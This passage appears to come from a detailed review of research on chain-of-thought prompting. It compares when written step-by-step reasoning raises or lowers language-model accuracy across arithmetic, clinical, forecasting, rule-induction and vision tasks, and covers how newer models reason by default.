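| Worked examples of a method for single stacks only | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

The instruction to think step by step barely helped, while worked examples raised GPT-4's accuracy by as much as 55 points. Stechly and colleagues conclude that a prompt has to be extremely specific to the problem to help much. Their results support a slightly weaker claim, since the general method did nearly as well as the narrow one for both GPT-4 models and better for Claude 3 Opus. They have stronger evidence that accuracy falls steeply, whichever prompt is used, as the stacks grow taller than those in the examples, whereas a conventional planning program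 solved every problem.

GPT-4 Turbo failed in the same way at joining the last letters of a list of words and at simplifying long bracketed sums. Following a series of coin flips, which requires little more than keeping count, was a partial exception. With examples, the model made no mistakes on up to four flips, and its accuracy stayed above 90% until about 30 flips.

The error formula in the last section predicts some decline in accuracy with length, but Stechly and colleagues argue that this decline can't explain the failure on the bracketed sums. They gave five models all 118 possible one-digit sums with one-digit answers, and every model got all of them right. They conclude that the models failed to learn the procedure. This is fairly good evidence, but it doesn't quite rule out accumulated errors. In a long expression, a model also has to find the innermost bracket and copy everything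 else correctly, and it could make mistakes there even if it did every sum correctly.

None of these was a reasoning model, and the stack heights at which they failed are out of date. Kwa and colleagues measured rapid growth in the length of software tasks that models can complete, which suggests that the limit is now much higher. The experiment is still a useful warning about tests with short problems. The problems in GSM8K take at most eight steps, so a gain there is weak evidence of a gain on problems that take 50.

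### Clinical reasoning

Two small studies found that step-by-step prompting had uneven effects on medical questions, which involve both knowledge and inference. In *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025) gave six models a short clinical text and a statement, and asked whether the text supported the statement, contradicted it or left it open. In one item, a patient with severe kidney disease takes a dose of metformin that is dangerous for her, and the statement is that the treatment will help her.

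Jullien and colleagues found a mean accuracy of 0.196 with what they call direct prompting and 0.226 with step-by-step prompting. GPT-4o mini gained the most, at 0.078, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't change and o3 fell slightly. In a separate test of whether the models knew the relevant facts, such as that a dose was unsafe, the models were right 92% of the time. The researchers conclude that models have the knowledge but can't use it, and that chains of thought often only justify an answer the model has already reached.

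The three-point gain is weak evidence. The benchmark has only 40 items, both scores are below the roughly one-third that random guessing between three answers would get, and some of the reference answers look doubtful. For instance, one text reports that 40% of wounds had healed after treatment, with no untreated group for comparison, and the statement to be judged is that the drug speeds up healing. The template for these items marks "contradiction" as correct, but the paper's discussion treats "neutral" as correct, which seems the better answer.

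The baseline is also weak. The "direct" prompt left out the request to explain the reasoning but didn't tell the model to answer immediately, so it was a default prompt. Three of the six models, o3, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are reasoning models that would have worked through the problem anyway. Their average gain was about 0.015, compared with 0.045 for the other three. We would expect a smaller gain if their baseline answers already involved reasoning, but with so few items the difference could easily be chance.

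Chai and Zomorrodi (2025), in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, tested models on each stage of diagnosis in 36 textbook cases. They used MedPrompt, which combines step-by-step reasoning with solved examples and repeated runs that reorder the answer options. MedPrompt raised ChatGPT-4o's score for choosing the right diagnostic tests from 30.8% to 50.7%, but lowered its score for listing the conditions that might explain the symptoms from 71.1% to 56.0%. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning switched off, also improved at choosing tests.

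MedPrompt changes several things at once, so these figures don't isolate the effect of reasoning. Few of the differences were statistically significant. The way Chai and Zomorrodi divided the cases may also have counted against step-by-step prompting and caused part of the fall. They first asked each model to think step by step, then used cases it got right as examples and put cases it got wrong in the test set. Part of the rise could come from the scoring. The score is the share of correct options that the model selected, so a prompt that simply led it to order more tests would raise it.

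### Gains on knowledge questions

Hebenstreit et al. (2024), in *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models*, report robust gains on the kind of question where Sprague and colleagues found almost none. They tested nine reasoning prompts on six models from 2023 or earlier, using 198 multiple-choice questions on everyday knowledge, science and medicine, 33 from each of six datasets. Their score corrects for guessing, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

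GPT-4 scored 0.71 with the question alone and between 0.74 and 0.83 with the nine reasoning prompts. All nine improved the score, which is hard to dismiss even though they ran on the same questions. The size of the gain is less certain, because 0.83 is the best of nine scores and probably owes something to luck. Averaged over the six models, that prompt raised the score only from 0.49 to 0.53, and the confidence intervals overlap. Google's Flan-T5 fell from 0.49 to 0.44 with it.

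Hebenstreit et al.'s results by dataset are closer to Sprague and colleagues' than the overall claim suggests. "Let's think step by step" nearly doubled the average score on StrategyQA, from 0.24 to 0.46, but made almost no difference on CommonsenseQA and lowered the score on elementary science questions from 0.84 to 0.79. The study also used a default prompt as the baseline, so GPT-4 may have done some reasoning unprompted, in which case the results understate how much written steps helped it.

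Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, found a clearer gain from step-by-step prompting with newer models. They asked models questions such as which of two rivers is longer or which of two cities has more people, and separately asked for the numbers themselves. The models often gave answers that contradicted their own figures, and would have done better by following those figures. Irrelevant cues swayed their answers instead, such as which river the question mentioned first or which was more famous.

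Three Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, were 5 to 9 points more accurate when they reasoned before answering. Their answers also agreed with their own figures more often, by nearly the same margin. The questions contained no equals sign, but the execution account can still partly explain the gain, because comparing two numbers is a simple calculation and writing them down makes them easier to use.

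The responses don't fit that explanation very well. Lehmann and colleagues read a sample and found that the model often seemed to choose first and then produce numbers to support its choice. Sometimes it skipped the reasoning. Qwen3's developers also trained it to reason, so the comparison switches a trained ability on and off, which may have a larger effect than prompting a model without that training.

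### Ceilings, floors and extra computation

A gain can be hard to see if models already score close to the maximum. GPT-4o got 98.1% on an easy set of science questions with the direct prompt, so written steps could add at most 1.9 points. They added 0.8, which removed about two fifths of its errors. The real maximum may also be well below 100%. Hebenstreit et al. found that some popular datasets contain questions with more than one reasonable answer, and that better models tended to point this out and decline to choose, which earns no credit on a multiple-choice test.

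Ceiling effects could therefore explain some of the missing gains on commonsense tests. They are a poor explanation for LSAT logical reasoning or MuSiQue, where the average score for direct answers was around 65% and step-by-step prompting still didn't help. Step-by-step prompting removed 77% of errors on GSM8K, but only 14% on StrategyQA and none on the LSAT questions.

A test can also be too hard to show whether step-by-step prompting helps. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions that the Wharton researchers have also used, Sprague and colleagues' models averaged about 24% with either prompt, which is no better than guessing among the four options. We can't tell from this result whether steps would help a model that could do the science, and the same is true of the LSAT logic games.

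The gains in school arithmetic are also likely to shrink over time as direct-prompt scores approach 100%, even if written steps remain just as useful on longer problems. GPT-4o already got 58.8% on GSM8K with the direct prompt, compared with 10.4% for GPT-3 in 2022.

Another objection is that the comparison favours chain-of-thought, because a step-by-step response uses far more computation than a direct one. Sprague and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a fair test would give both methods the same amount, for example by letting the model answer directly several times with different prompts and combining the results. Suppose a model gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right. If its mistakes were independent, a majority vote over three direct answers would be right 78% of the time. Real mistakes tend to repeat, so the improvement would be smaller, but 0.7 points would be enough to match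 the gain from chain-of-thought that the survey found outside mathematics, logic and symbolic tasks.

Voting over direct answers is unlikely to close the gap on GSM8K, because each answer still comes from a single pass through the model's layers, and asking again doesn't make that pass any longer. The benefit of the extra computation from writing out steps depends on the task. GPT-4o wrote about 1,000 characters before its answer on both GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, but its accuracy rose by 37 points on GSM8K and fell by 0.8 points on CommonsenseQA.

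## When written reasoning lowers accuracy

GPT-4o's 0.8-point drop on CommonsenseQA is small enough to be chance. On some other tasks, writing out steps has lowered the same model's accuracy by more than 20 points. Researchers have found several causes, but they haven't tested all of them on recent models.

| What goes wrong | Typical task | Newest models tested | Effect of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
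| Words are a poor fit for the material | Recognising a face | 2024 | Mostly lower accuracy |
| Reasoning gets in the way of a remembered answer | Forecasting an event that is already over | Late 2025 (GPT-5.1) | Worse forecasts |
| The model settles on a wrong rule | Continuing a pattern from examples | Early 2025 | Lower accuracy on average |
| The model reasons for too long | Trick questions with an easy answer | 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | Gains on some questions, losses on others |
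| The model misreads an image | Counting mugs in a picture | 2026 | Small gains |

There is evidence that long reasoning has uneven effects in 2026 models and helps little on vision tasks. Older models showed the largest losses in accuracy, and these losses may be smaller in newer models.

### Tasks where thinking also hurts people

In a 1990 experiment by the psychologists Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler, people watched a video of a bank robbery and later tried to pick out the robber from eight similar faces. Of those who first wrote a description of the robber's face, 38% chose correctly, compared with 64% of those who did an unrelated task.

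Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used findings like this to predict where chain-of-thought would hurt models. They expected a loss on tasks where thinking in words makes people worse, provided the reason also applies to models. For example, faces are hard for both people and models to describe in words, but the limited working memory that hinders people is not a problem for a model that can look back at its whole prompt.

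They chose six tasks that thinking makes people worse at, and expected models to get worse at three of them:

- **Hidden letter rules.** The model sees 15 strings of letters that follow unstated rules, and has to say whether a new string follows them too. Half of the 4,400 test strings do, and the others have one wrong letter.
- **Faces.** The model sees a face and has to find the same person among five faces that all fit the same description, such as a young woman with long, curly red hair. There are 500 of these problems.
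- **Vehicles with exceptions.** The model sorts ten vehicles into two classes, with feedback after each guess, and repeats the list until it gets all ten right or has made 15 passes. An obvious rule works for about eight of the ten. The licence plate identifies each vehicle, so the model can also simply remember the answers.

The table shows results with the baseline prompt, then with the step-by-step prompt.

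| Model | Letter rules (% correct) | Faces (% correct) | Vehicles (passes needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5 → 64.4 | 64.0 → 51.2 | 2.9 → 12.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7 → 62.7 | 44.0 → 29.6 | 2.4 → 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9 → 67.7 | 97.8 → 94.8 | 2.3 → 6.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0 → 62.0 | 66.0 → 54.6 | Not tested |

The vehicle task shows the failure most clearly. When GPT-4o reasoned before each guess, it stayed at about eight out of ten correct, the score it would get by following the obvious rule, even though its input already contained all the correct answers from earlier passes. With the direct prompt, it usually got all ten right by the second or third pass.

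In the letter task, the baseline prompt included an instruction to answer only "Yes" or "No". The face task used a default prompt as its baseline. The model may have reasoned under that prompt without being asked, which would make the measured loss in accuracy smaller than the true loss.

The study's most quoted figure, a drop of 36.3 points, compares two different models. On 440 of the letter problems, GPT-4o scored 94.0% with the direct prompt, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 57.7%. The models differ in their training as well as in whether they reason. Nobody could switch off o1-preview's reasoning, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning itself.

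Comparing GPT-4o with and without written reasoning is more informative than comparing different models. Its accuracy fell by 23.1 points across all 4,400 problems when it reasoned before answering. On a subset of 440, accuracy fell from 94.0% to 62.5%, nearly as large a difference as the one between models. The 23.1-point drop is the better estimate because the problems in the subset were unusually easy for GPT-4o to answer directly.

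Results on the other three tasks varied. When models had to spot contradictory statements, step-by-step prompting raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of problems, but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 73.2% to 68.2%. It made no significant difference to accuracy on a puzzle about tilting cups of water. It usually helped models choose the best of four apartments from long lists of features, although Llama 3.1 70B did much worse with it because it often reasoned without giving an answer.

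Liu and colleagues reported no negative effects on these three tasks in their 2024 preprint, but in the 2025 conference version they more accurately call the effects mixed. Their second condition also requires a lot of judgement, because it isn't always obvious whether a human limitation applies to a model. Still, psychology seems to be a good place to look for failures. On a conference poster, Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with 378 from Sprague and colleagues and found that losses were both more common and larger in their own.

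### Forecasts of events the model already knows about

A direct answer can also be accurate because the model remembers it. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether any new country would join NATO in 2023. Of these questions, 201 were resolved before the models' earliest training cutoff and 276 after the latest.

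The models answered with probabilities, and the researchers scored them using the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Step-by-step prompting made forecasts worse on the earlier questions and better on the later ones. Li and colleagues think that a direct prompt lets the model draw on the outcome it has memorized, while writing out an argument first makes it rely more on the argument and less on that memory. This would not hurt forecasts on the later questions, because the model has no memorized outcomes for them.

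The scores are good evidence that the models had memorized outcomes from their training data. The models averaged 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones, while human forecasters scored about the same on both sets, at 0.232 and 0.243. On questions from the last three months of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1, whose training data ended earlier, scored 0.204.

The evidence that reasoning blocks recall is weaker, because the same pattern would appear if reasoning only made forecasts more cautious. Suppose a model remembers that an event happened, and reasoning lowers its forecast from 95% to 80%. Its Brier score worsens from 0.0025 to 0.04, although the forecast still favors the right outcome. Then suppose it assigns 90% probability to each of its answers on unfamiliar questions, but only 60% are right. Lowering that probability to 60% improves its score from 0.33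 to 0.24.

Written reasoning doesn't always stop models from using what they remember, either. The researchers also told models to use only what people knew before 2023. With that instruction, the choice between direct and step-by-step prompts made little difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash still answered the NATO question with 100% confidence, after a chain-of-thought that listed parliamentary votes from after the cutoff.

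Under either explanation, old questions are a poor test of whether reasoning helps. If a benchmark's answers are in the training data, the model can recall them when prompted directly, so the CoT gain will probably look smaller than on new questions.

### Finding a rule from examples

A prompt might show that [2, 5, 9] becomes [9, 5, 2] and that [4, 1] becomes [1, 4], then ask what [7, 3, 8] becomes. The model has to work out that the rule is to reverse the list. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on 8,594 similar problems involving grids of symbols, sets of numbers and invented languages. The examples gave inputs and outputs but no working.

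Direct answers were accurate about 30% of the time on average, compared with about 25% for step-by-step prompting, a difference of 5.1 percentage points. Tree-of-thought prompting, in which the model explores several lines of reasoning, was the least accurate, at about 20%. The larger models sometimes did as well with reasoning as without it.

The relative loss was greatest on symbolic problems such as the grids, which is surprising because symbolic tasks gained the most in Sprague and colleagues' survey. The results probably differ because a model has already learned the procedure for arithmetic and only has to carry it out, whereas in these problems it has to work out the procedure first. When Zheng and colleagues tested the two stages separately, models were better at applying a given rule than at working one out.

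Models sometimes reached the right answer despite using a wrong rule. On one of the invented languages, 16.7% of their step-by-step answers were right, but they both found the rule and applied it correctly only 5.3% of the time. As in the shift-cipher study, the written steps were only part of what produced the answer.

Zheng and colleagues also suspected that reasoning lowers accuracy simply by putting text between the examples and the answer. To test this, they had models recite up to eight Shakespeare sonnets, or count down from as high as 400, before answering. Accuracy generally fell as the irrelevant text got longer. In another test, they moved a model's written reasoning ahead of the examples, so that the answer came right after the examples. Accuracy improved substantially but stayed below that of direct answers.

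Distance therefore seems to explain only part of the loss. On two of the datasets, reciting or counting did less harm than real reasoning, even when it took up more space. Greenblatt, by contrast, found that counting helps with maths problems. The difference may be because those models were newer or the maths depended less on a set of examples.

Reasoning models at the time didn't solve the problem. DeepSeek R1 averaged 26.8% on three of the datasets, compared with 26.5% for direct answers from DeepSeek-V3, and used about 13 times as many tokens. The two models share a base, so comparing them is fairer than comparing o1-preview with GPT-4o. R1 was among the first reasoning models, though, so its scores are probably a poor guide to what current ones can do.

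### Reasoning for too long

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where reasoning models do worse the longer they think. One simple task is to count the fruits when you have an apple and an orange, with irrelevant probabilities or computer code added to the prompt. The correct answer to all 5,000 questions of this type is 2.

Claude Opus 4 answered nearly all the questions correctly without reasoning. When it was asked to reason at length, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% on questions that included probabilities and to about 80% on those that included code. It tended to try to use everything in the prompt, including irrelevant details.

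OpenAI's o3 was better at ignoring such distractions but could be misled by a familiar puzzle. One question describes a room of people with a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models often recognised the birthday paradox and started the complicated calculation that usually goes with it. At set reasoning levels, o3 did better when extra distractions made the paradox harder to recognise.

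The study also included a more realistic task, predicting students' grades from facts about their lives. Study time was the best predictor, correlating at 0.73 with the real grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave less weight to study time and more to sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted little. Showing it 16 example students with their grades largely fixed this.

The researchers compared different lengths of reasoning in two ways, one of which gives much better evidence than the other. In some tests they asked for a particular amount of reasoning, and in others they let the model decide, collected five responses to each question, and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. In the second kind of test, with five distractions in the prompt, DeepSeek R1's accuracy on the fruit questions fell from 70% to 30% as the responses got longer.

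The second method can mislead because a model may write more when it has already gone wrong. On logic puzzles, for example, the longest responses were less accurate than the shortest ones for all three models the study examines in detail. These long responses contained a lot of second-guessing, often after the model had run into a contradiction. But when the researchers set the amount of reasoning, more of it improved Claude Opus 4's overall score on the same puzzles and had no clear effect on o3's. In some of these cases, long reasoning was probably a result of failure rather than its cause.

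Gema and colleagues also designed most of these tasks to expose failures. On GSM8K, MultiArith and two other arithmetic tests, the models stayed accurate no matter how long they reasoned.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises with the length of reasoning and then falls, which suggests that a moderate length is often best. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives two explanations for the fall. One, from Wu and colleagues, is that errors build up over the steps, as in the error formula. They also find that more capable models need shorter chains. The other explanation, which is the paper's own, is that a model's attention has a limited capacity, which a long chain can exceed even if no single step is hard.

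Similar problems appear outside mathematics. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning went along with more failures in tasks about what a character in a story knows or believes. Capping the number of reasoning tokens helped, which suggests that the length itself caused some of the failures. Models also tended to start from one of the answer options and look for reasons to justify it. They did better when they had to reason before looking at the options.

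*BrainBench* (2026), which tested Claude Opus 4.6 and other models on commonsense questions, found that extended thinking lowered accuracy on some questions about everyday physics and some with tricky wording. The extra reasoning could lead the model to abandon a correct first answer. Extended thinking did help on questions about what a speaker really meant, where the literal reading is often wrong.

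### Misreading an image

Current models get most easy questions right, and many of their remaining mistakes involve images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find simple, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture aren't steaming. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right every time over repeated runs and close variants of a question. More reasoning doesn't necessarily fix this unreliability, since the Wharton researchers found that step-by-step prompting can make answers less consistent.

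Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning improved accuracy far less on visual tasks than on text and symbolic tasks. Accuracy still rose slightly rather than falling, so this doesn't confirm the face-recognition results from 2024, but the two findings may have a common cause. A model that has overlooked the steam above one mug will probably miscount the mugs again, even with a longer chain-of-thought.

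The 73% depends partly on how Kelly and colleagues chose their questions. They started only from questions that at least one of five recent models had got wrong in four tries, so we can't infer from it what share of mistakes in ordinary use are visual. But they chose the text questions the same way, so the selection doesn't obviously explain why reasoning helped so much less with images. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, which suggests that the problem with perception isn't limited to one set of questions.

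## Models that reason without being asked

In 2022, researchers could usually get a baseline without reasoning by leaving out the step-by-step prompt. This stopped being enough when developers began training models on worked solutions, because these models often write out steps without being asked. Some of the leading models of 2026 have no setting to turn reasoning off.

### How training makes reasoning the default

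Models can produce a chain-of-thought before anyone trains them specifically to do so. Developers start by training a model to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. In *Chain of Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 that had gone through only this first stage. They asked it how many apples someone and their dad have in total if the person has 3 and the dad has 2 more than that. The most probable first token was "5", which led to the wrong answer "5 apples".

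They then made the model start with its other likely tokens. When it started with "I", it wrote that the dad has 5 apples and that 3 + 5 = 8, which is correct. Starting with "You" also led to the correct answer with the steps written out, while "We" and "The" led to the wrong answer, 5. Greedy decoding would have missed the two correct responses because it always takes the most probable token. The model's confidence in its final answer was also higher after it worked through the problem, so a program can use that confidence to pick out responses that contain reasoning.

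Further training can make a worked solution the model's most likely response to a question. One method is fine-tuning, in which developers continue training the model on a smaller set of examples. If each example is a question followed by a worked solution, with no instruction to reason, the model learns to give the opening words of such a solution a higher probability after a question alone.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each question many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely, so nobody has to write the solutions. Suppose a model writes out steps in 10% of its attempts, and is right 80% of the time when it does and 20% of the time when it doesn't. In 100 attempts, it gets 8 right with steps and 18 right without. If developers train it to imitate only its correct attempts, it will write out steps 8 times out of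 26, or 31% of the time. The next table repeats the calculation, assuming both accuracies stay the same.

| Rounds of training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with written steps | 10% | 31% | 64% | 88% | 97% |

Real methods are more complicated, but they also raise the share wherever steps improve accuracy. Where steps make no difference to accuracy, the same calculation leaves the share at 10%. A model could therefore learn to reason by default on only some kinds of questions.

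Reasoning models learn in training to generate an internal "thinking process" before they respond, according to Google Cloud's documentation page *Thinking*. In one of its examples, the whole prompt is "solve x^2 + 4x + 4 = 0", with no request to reason step by step or check the answer. A summary of the model's thinking shows that it factored the equation, checked the result with the quadratic formula and by completing the square, and then substituted the answer back into the equation.

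Many of these models keep their reasoning separate from the reply. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, the company's API returns only the final output by default. Developers can request a summary of the reasoning, but the full reasoning is returned only in encrypted form. The API also reports how many tokens the reasoning used. In Google's sample output for a puzzle about three people in three coloured houses, the reasoning took 297 tokens and the visible answer 171, so a tester who read only the answer would miss nearly two thirds of what the model wrote.

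### ChatGPT in 2023

The first clear case of reasoning by default came soon after OpenAI opened ChatGPT to developers. In *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated Kojima and colleagues' direct and step-by-step prompts on twelve datasets. They added a default condition, in which they sent the question alone, then sent the model its own reply and asked for the final answer.

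One question describes a tower of 32 blocks, of which 4 are blue, twice as many are yellow and the rest are red. Given only the question, two earlier OpenAI models answered 8 and 16 red blocks without showing any working. ChatGPT set up an equation and correctly answered 20.

The table gives ChatGPT's accuracy in percent, followed by the CoT gain against each baseline in percentage points.

| Dataset | Direct | Default | Step-by-step | Gain over direct | Gain over default |
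|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 44.0 | 75.8 | 74.4 | +30.4 | −1.4 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 31.1 | 53.5 | 53.9 | +22.8 | +0.4 |
| MultiArith | 79.0 | 91.8 | 96.0 | +17.0 | +4.2 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 76.7 | 81.1 | 78.1 | +1.4 | −3.0 |
| SingleEQ (arithmetic) | 87.8 | 90.7 | 89.8 | +2.0 | −0.9 |
| AddSub (arithmetic) | 86.3 | 87.3 | 81.8 | −4.5 | −5.5 |
| Date understanding | 46.1 | 68.0 | 70.7 | +24.6 | +2.7 |
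| Object tracking | 30.7 | 27.7 | 58.9 | +28.2 | +31.2 |
| Joining last letters | 1.0 | 2.6 | 70.4 | +69.4 | +67.8 |
| Coin flips | 31.4 | 20.0 | 34.0 | +2.6 | +14.0 |
| StrategyQA | 63.1 | 55.5 | 55.9 | −7.2 | +0.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 74.0 | 73.2 | 68.3 | −5.7 | −4.9 |

On GSM8K, step-by-step prompting raised ChatGPT's accuracy by 30.4 points compared with direct answers, but lowered it by 1.4 points compared with the bare question. Written reasoning clearly helped, but ChatGPT already produced it when given only the question, so asking for it added nothing. AQuA follows the same pattern. On the three easiest arithmetic sets, direct answers were already 77% to 88% correct, which left less room for a gain.

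Chen and colleagues suggest that the explicit instruction may interfere with reasoning ChatGPT would have done anyway, since accuracy was lower with the instruction than with the bare question on four of the six arithmetic sets. Most of the losses are too small to support this. On GSM8K, the loss was 1.4 points, or about 18 of 1,319 questions. The largest loss was on AddSub, where step-by-step prompting had also lowered GPT-3's accuracy, from 72.2% to 69.6%.

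Object tracking gave the opposite result. These questions are like the puzzle of the five boxes, but with three people swapping coloured balls and three possible answers. In one of them, ChatGPT wrongly answered "brown ball" to both the direct prompt and the bare question, with no working. When the researchers asked for steps, it followed the swaps and correctly answered "red ball", although it also left Alice with a ball that Claire was holding. ChatGPT didn't write out steps on this task unless asked, and its accuracy across the 750 questions was no better than guessing with either baseline. With the step-by-step prompt, its accuracy was about 30 points higher.

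The researchers think ChatGPT memorized an instruction to reason step by step. OpenAI trained it on many tasks paired with instructions, and they think the arithmetic problems probably came with this one. The model would then reason step by step on similar problems even when the prompt didn't include the instruction. The researchers inferred this from the model's behaviour, without access to its training data, and call it a conjecture that needs more rigorous tests. In support, they cite the GPT-4 technical report, in which OpenAI confirms that it included GSM8K training problems in that model's training.

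One of their sample responses gives further support. In answering a GSM8K question about a boxer, ChatGPT put each calculation inside double angle brackets. Cobbe and colleagues had used that notation in GSM8K's training solutions so that a calculator could fill in the results. ChatGPT had therefore very probably learned from those solutions or similar text. The next section examines a rival explanation, instructions hidden by the provider, but these would be unlikely to produce such specific notation.

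Still, training on worked solutions could produce this behaviour without any memorized instruction. The pattern also appears outside arithmetic. On date questions, such as working out what day it was a week ago, accuracy was 21.9 points higher with the bare question than with the direct prompt. Chen and colleagues grouped these questions with the tasks where ChatGPT behaves like older models, but the scores look much more like those on GSM8K.

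They also propose using the lack of a CoT gain to detect which datasets a developer trained on, and suspect CommonsenseQA for this reason. That inference is weak, because a missing gain may only mean that steps don't help with those questions. Step-by-step prompting lowered GPT-3's accuracy on CommonsenseQA too, and Sprague and colleagues later found little benefit on such questions across 14 models. The coin-flip scores may also be unreliable, because ChatGPT scored well below 50% on these yes-or-no questions with every prompt. As with GPT-3's 12.7% on StrategyQA, the scoring program probably failed to read many of the answers.

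### The Wharton study of 2025

Meincke and colleagues made a similar three-way comparison with eight newer models. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at about PhD level. They asked each model every question 25 times with each prompt, for a total of 4,950 answers per model and prompt.

The direct prompt was "Answer directly without any explanation or thinking. Just provide the answer." The step-by-step prompt was "Think step by step." The default prompt contained only the question, without the line that prescribed an answer format in the other two conditions. This difference in formatting instructions probably does not matter much, but it means the conditions differed in more than whether they asked the model to reason.

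Five of the eight models were not reasoning models. Compared with the direct prompt, asking for steps raised average accuracy by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o mini had the smallest gain, 4.4 points, which was not statistically significant. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell in between.

Asking for steps helped only slightly compared with the default prompt. Given only the question, the models usually wrote a short passage of reasoning before answering, and for models that did this, asking for steps "had little impact". ChatGPT had done the same on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, two years earlier, but these were hard science questions and the models came from three companies. The models may have a broader tendency to explain their answers, since a memorized link between school arithmetic and step-by-step instructions can't explain this result.

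Much of the gain over the direct prompt is therefore better described as accuracy lost by telling a model not to reason. Meincke and colleagues caution users that asking for a direct answer can lower accuracy by suppressing reasoning the model would have done unasked.

Asking each question 25 times also showed how consistent each model was. For some models, step-by-step prompting raised average accuracy but reduced the number of questions they got right all 25 times. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 17.2 points on this stricter measure, or 34 of the 198 questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini also lost significantly, GPT-4o showed no significant change, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 10.1 points.

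Written steps can raise a model's average accuracy while making it less reliable on easy questions. Suppose a model always gets one question right when it answers directly, and gets another right 20% of the time. With written steps, these rates become 98% and 60%, so its average rises from 60% to 79%. But the chance of getting the first question right 25 times in a row falls from 100% to 0.98²⁵, or about 60%, and a perfect run on the second is still almost impossible. Someone who needs the same correct answer every time could therefore be better off with direct answers.

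The other three were reasoning models, and step-by-step prompting changed their average accuracy very little. Compared with the direct prompt, o3-mini gained 2.9 points and o4-mini gained 3.1, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3. It also became less consistent, answering 26 fewer questions correctly on all 25 tries and 14 fewer on at least 90% of tries.

These three figures are weak evidence about the value of reasoning, because the models probably reasoned under the direct prompt too. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* reports that the step-by-step prompt added about 10 to 20 seconds to a reasoning model's response, an increase of 20% to 80%. Even if the 10-second increase was the 80% one, the direct response took more than 12 seconds, far longer than a model needs to write the letter of a multiple-choice answer.

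The step-by-step prompt added 5 to 15 seconds, or 35% to 600%, to the response times of the five ordinary models. Meincke and colleagues think the prompt is rarely worth the extra time for reasoning models.

### Which models can answer without reasoning

The eight models in the Wharton study are now old. Current reasoning models usually have a reasoning setting, which may offer a cleaner baseline than a prompt if it can turn reasoning off. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes the company's setting as an effort level that guides how much the model thinks. The available levels vary by model, and the lowest is "none" on some, but reasoning can't be turned off on others.

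| Model | Can a developer turn reasoning off? |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Only the thinking at the start of a response |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes, except at the highest effort levels |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes, and it is off by default |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No, the lowest level is "low" |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna | Yes |
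| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash | No, the lowest level is "low" |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Not fully, the lowest level is "minimal" |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes |

The Claude entries come from Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* and the GPT entries from OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. Google's guide to thinking covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series and warns that the "minimal" setting doesn't guarantee that thinking is off. It doesn't cover Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released on October 13, 2026, so it doesn't establish whether developers can turn reasoning off in that model.

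Providers have been removing the option to turn thinking off. Claude Opus 4.8 thinks only if a developer asks it to. Anthropic turned thinking on by default in Claude Opus 5, released on July 24, 2026, and made it permanent in Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22. If a test program sent all three models the same request with no thinking setting, the baseline would include thinking for every model except Opus 4.8. OpenAI, similarly, dropped the "none" setting that GPT-6 Sol accepts from its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol.

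A model whose reasoning is "always on" may still answer some requests without reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking*, the model determines whether to think about each request and for how long. Most Claude models of this kind answer easy questions directly, but Claude Fable 5.2 thinks before almost every reply at high effort, its default level, and above. When the model determines whether to think, the baseline can include reasoning on the hard questions in a test but not on the easy ones.

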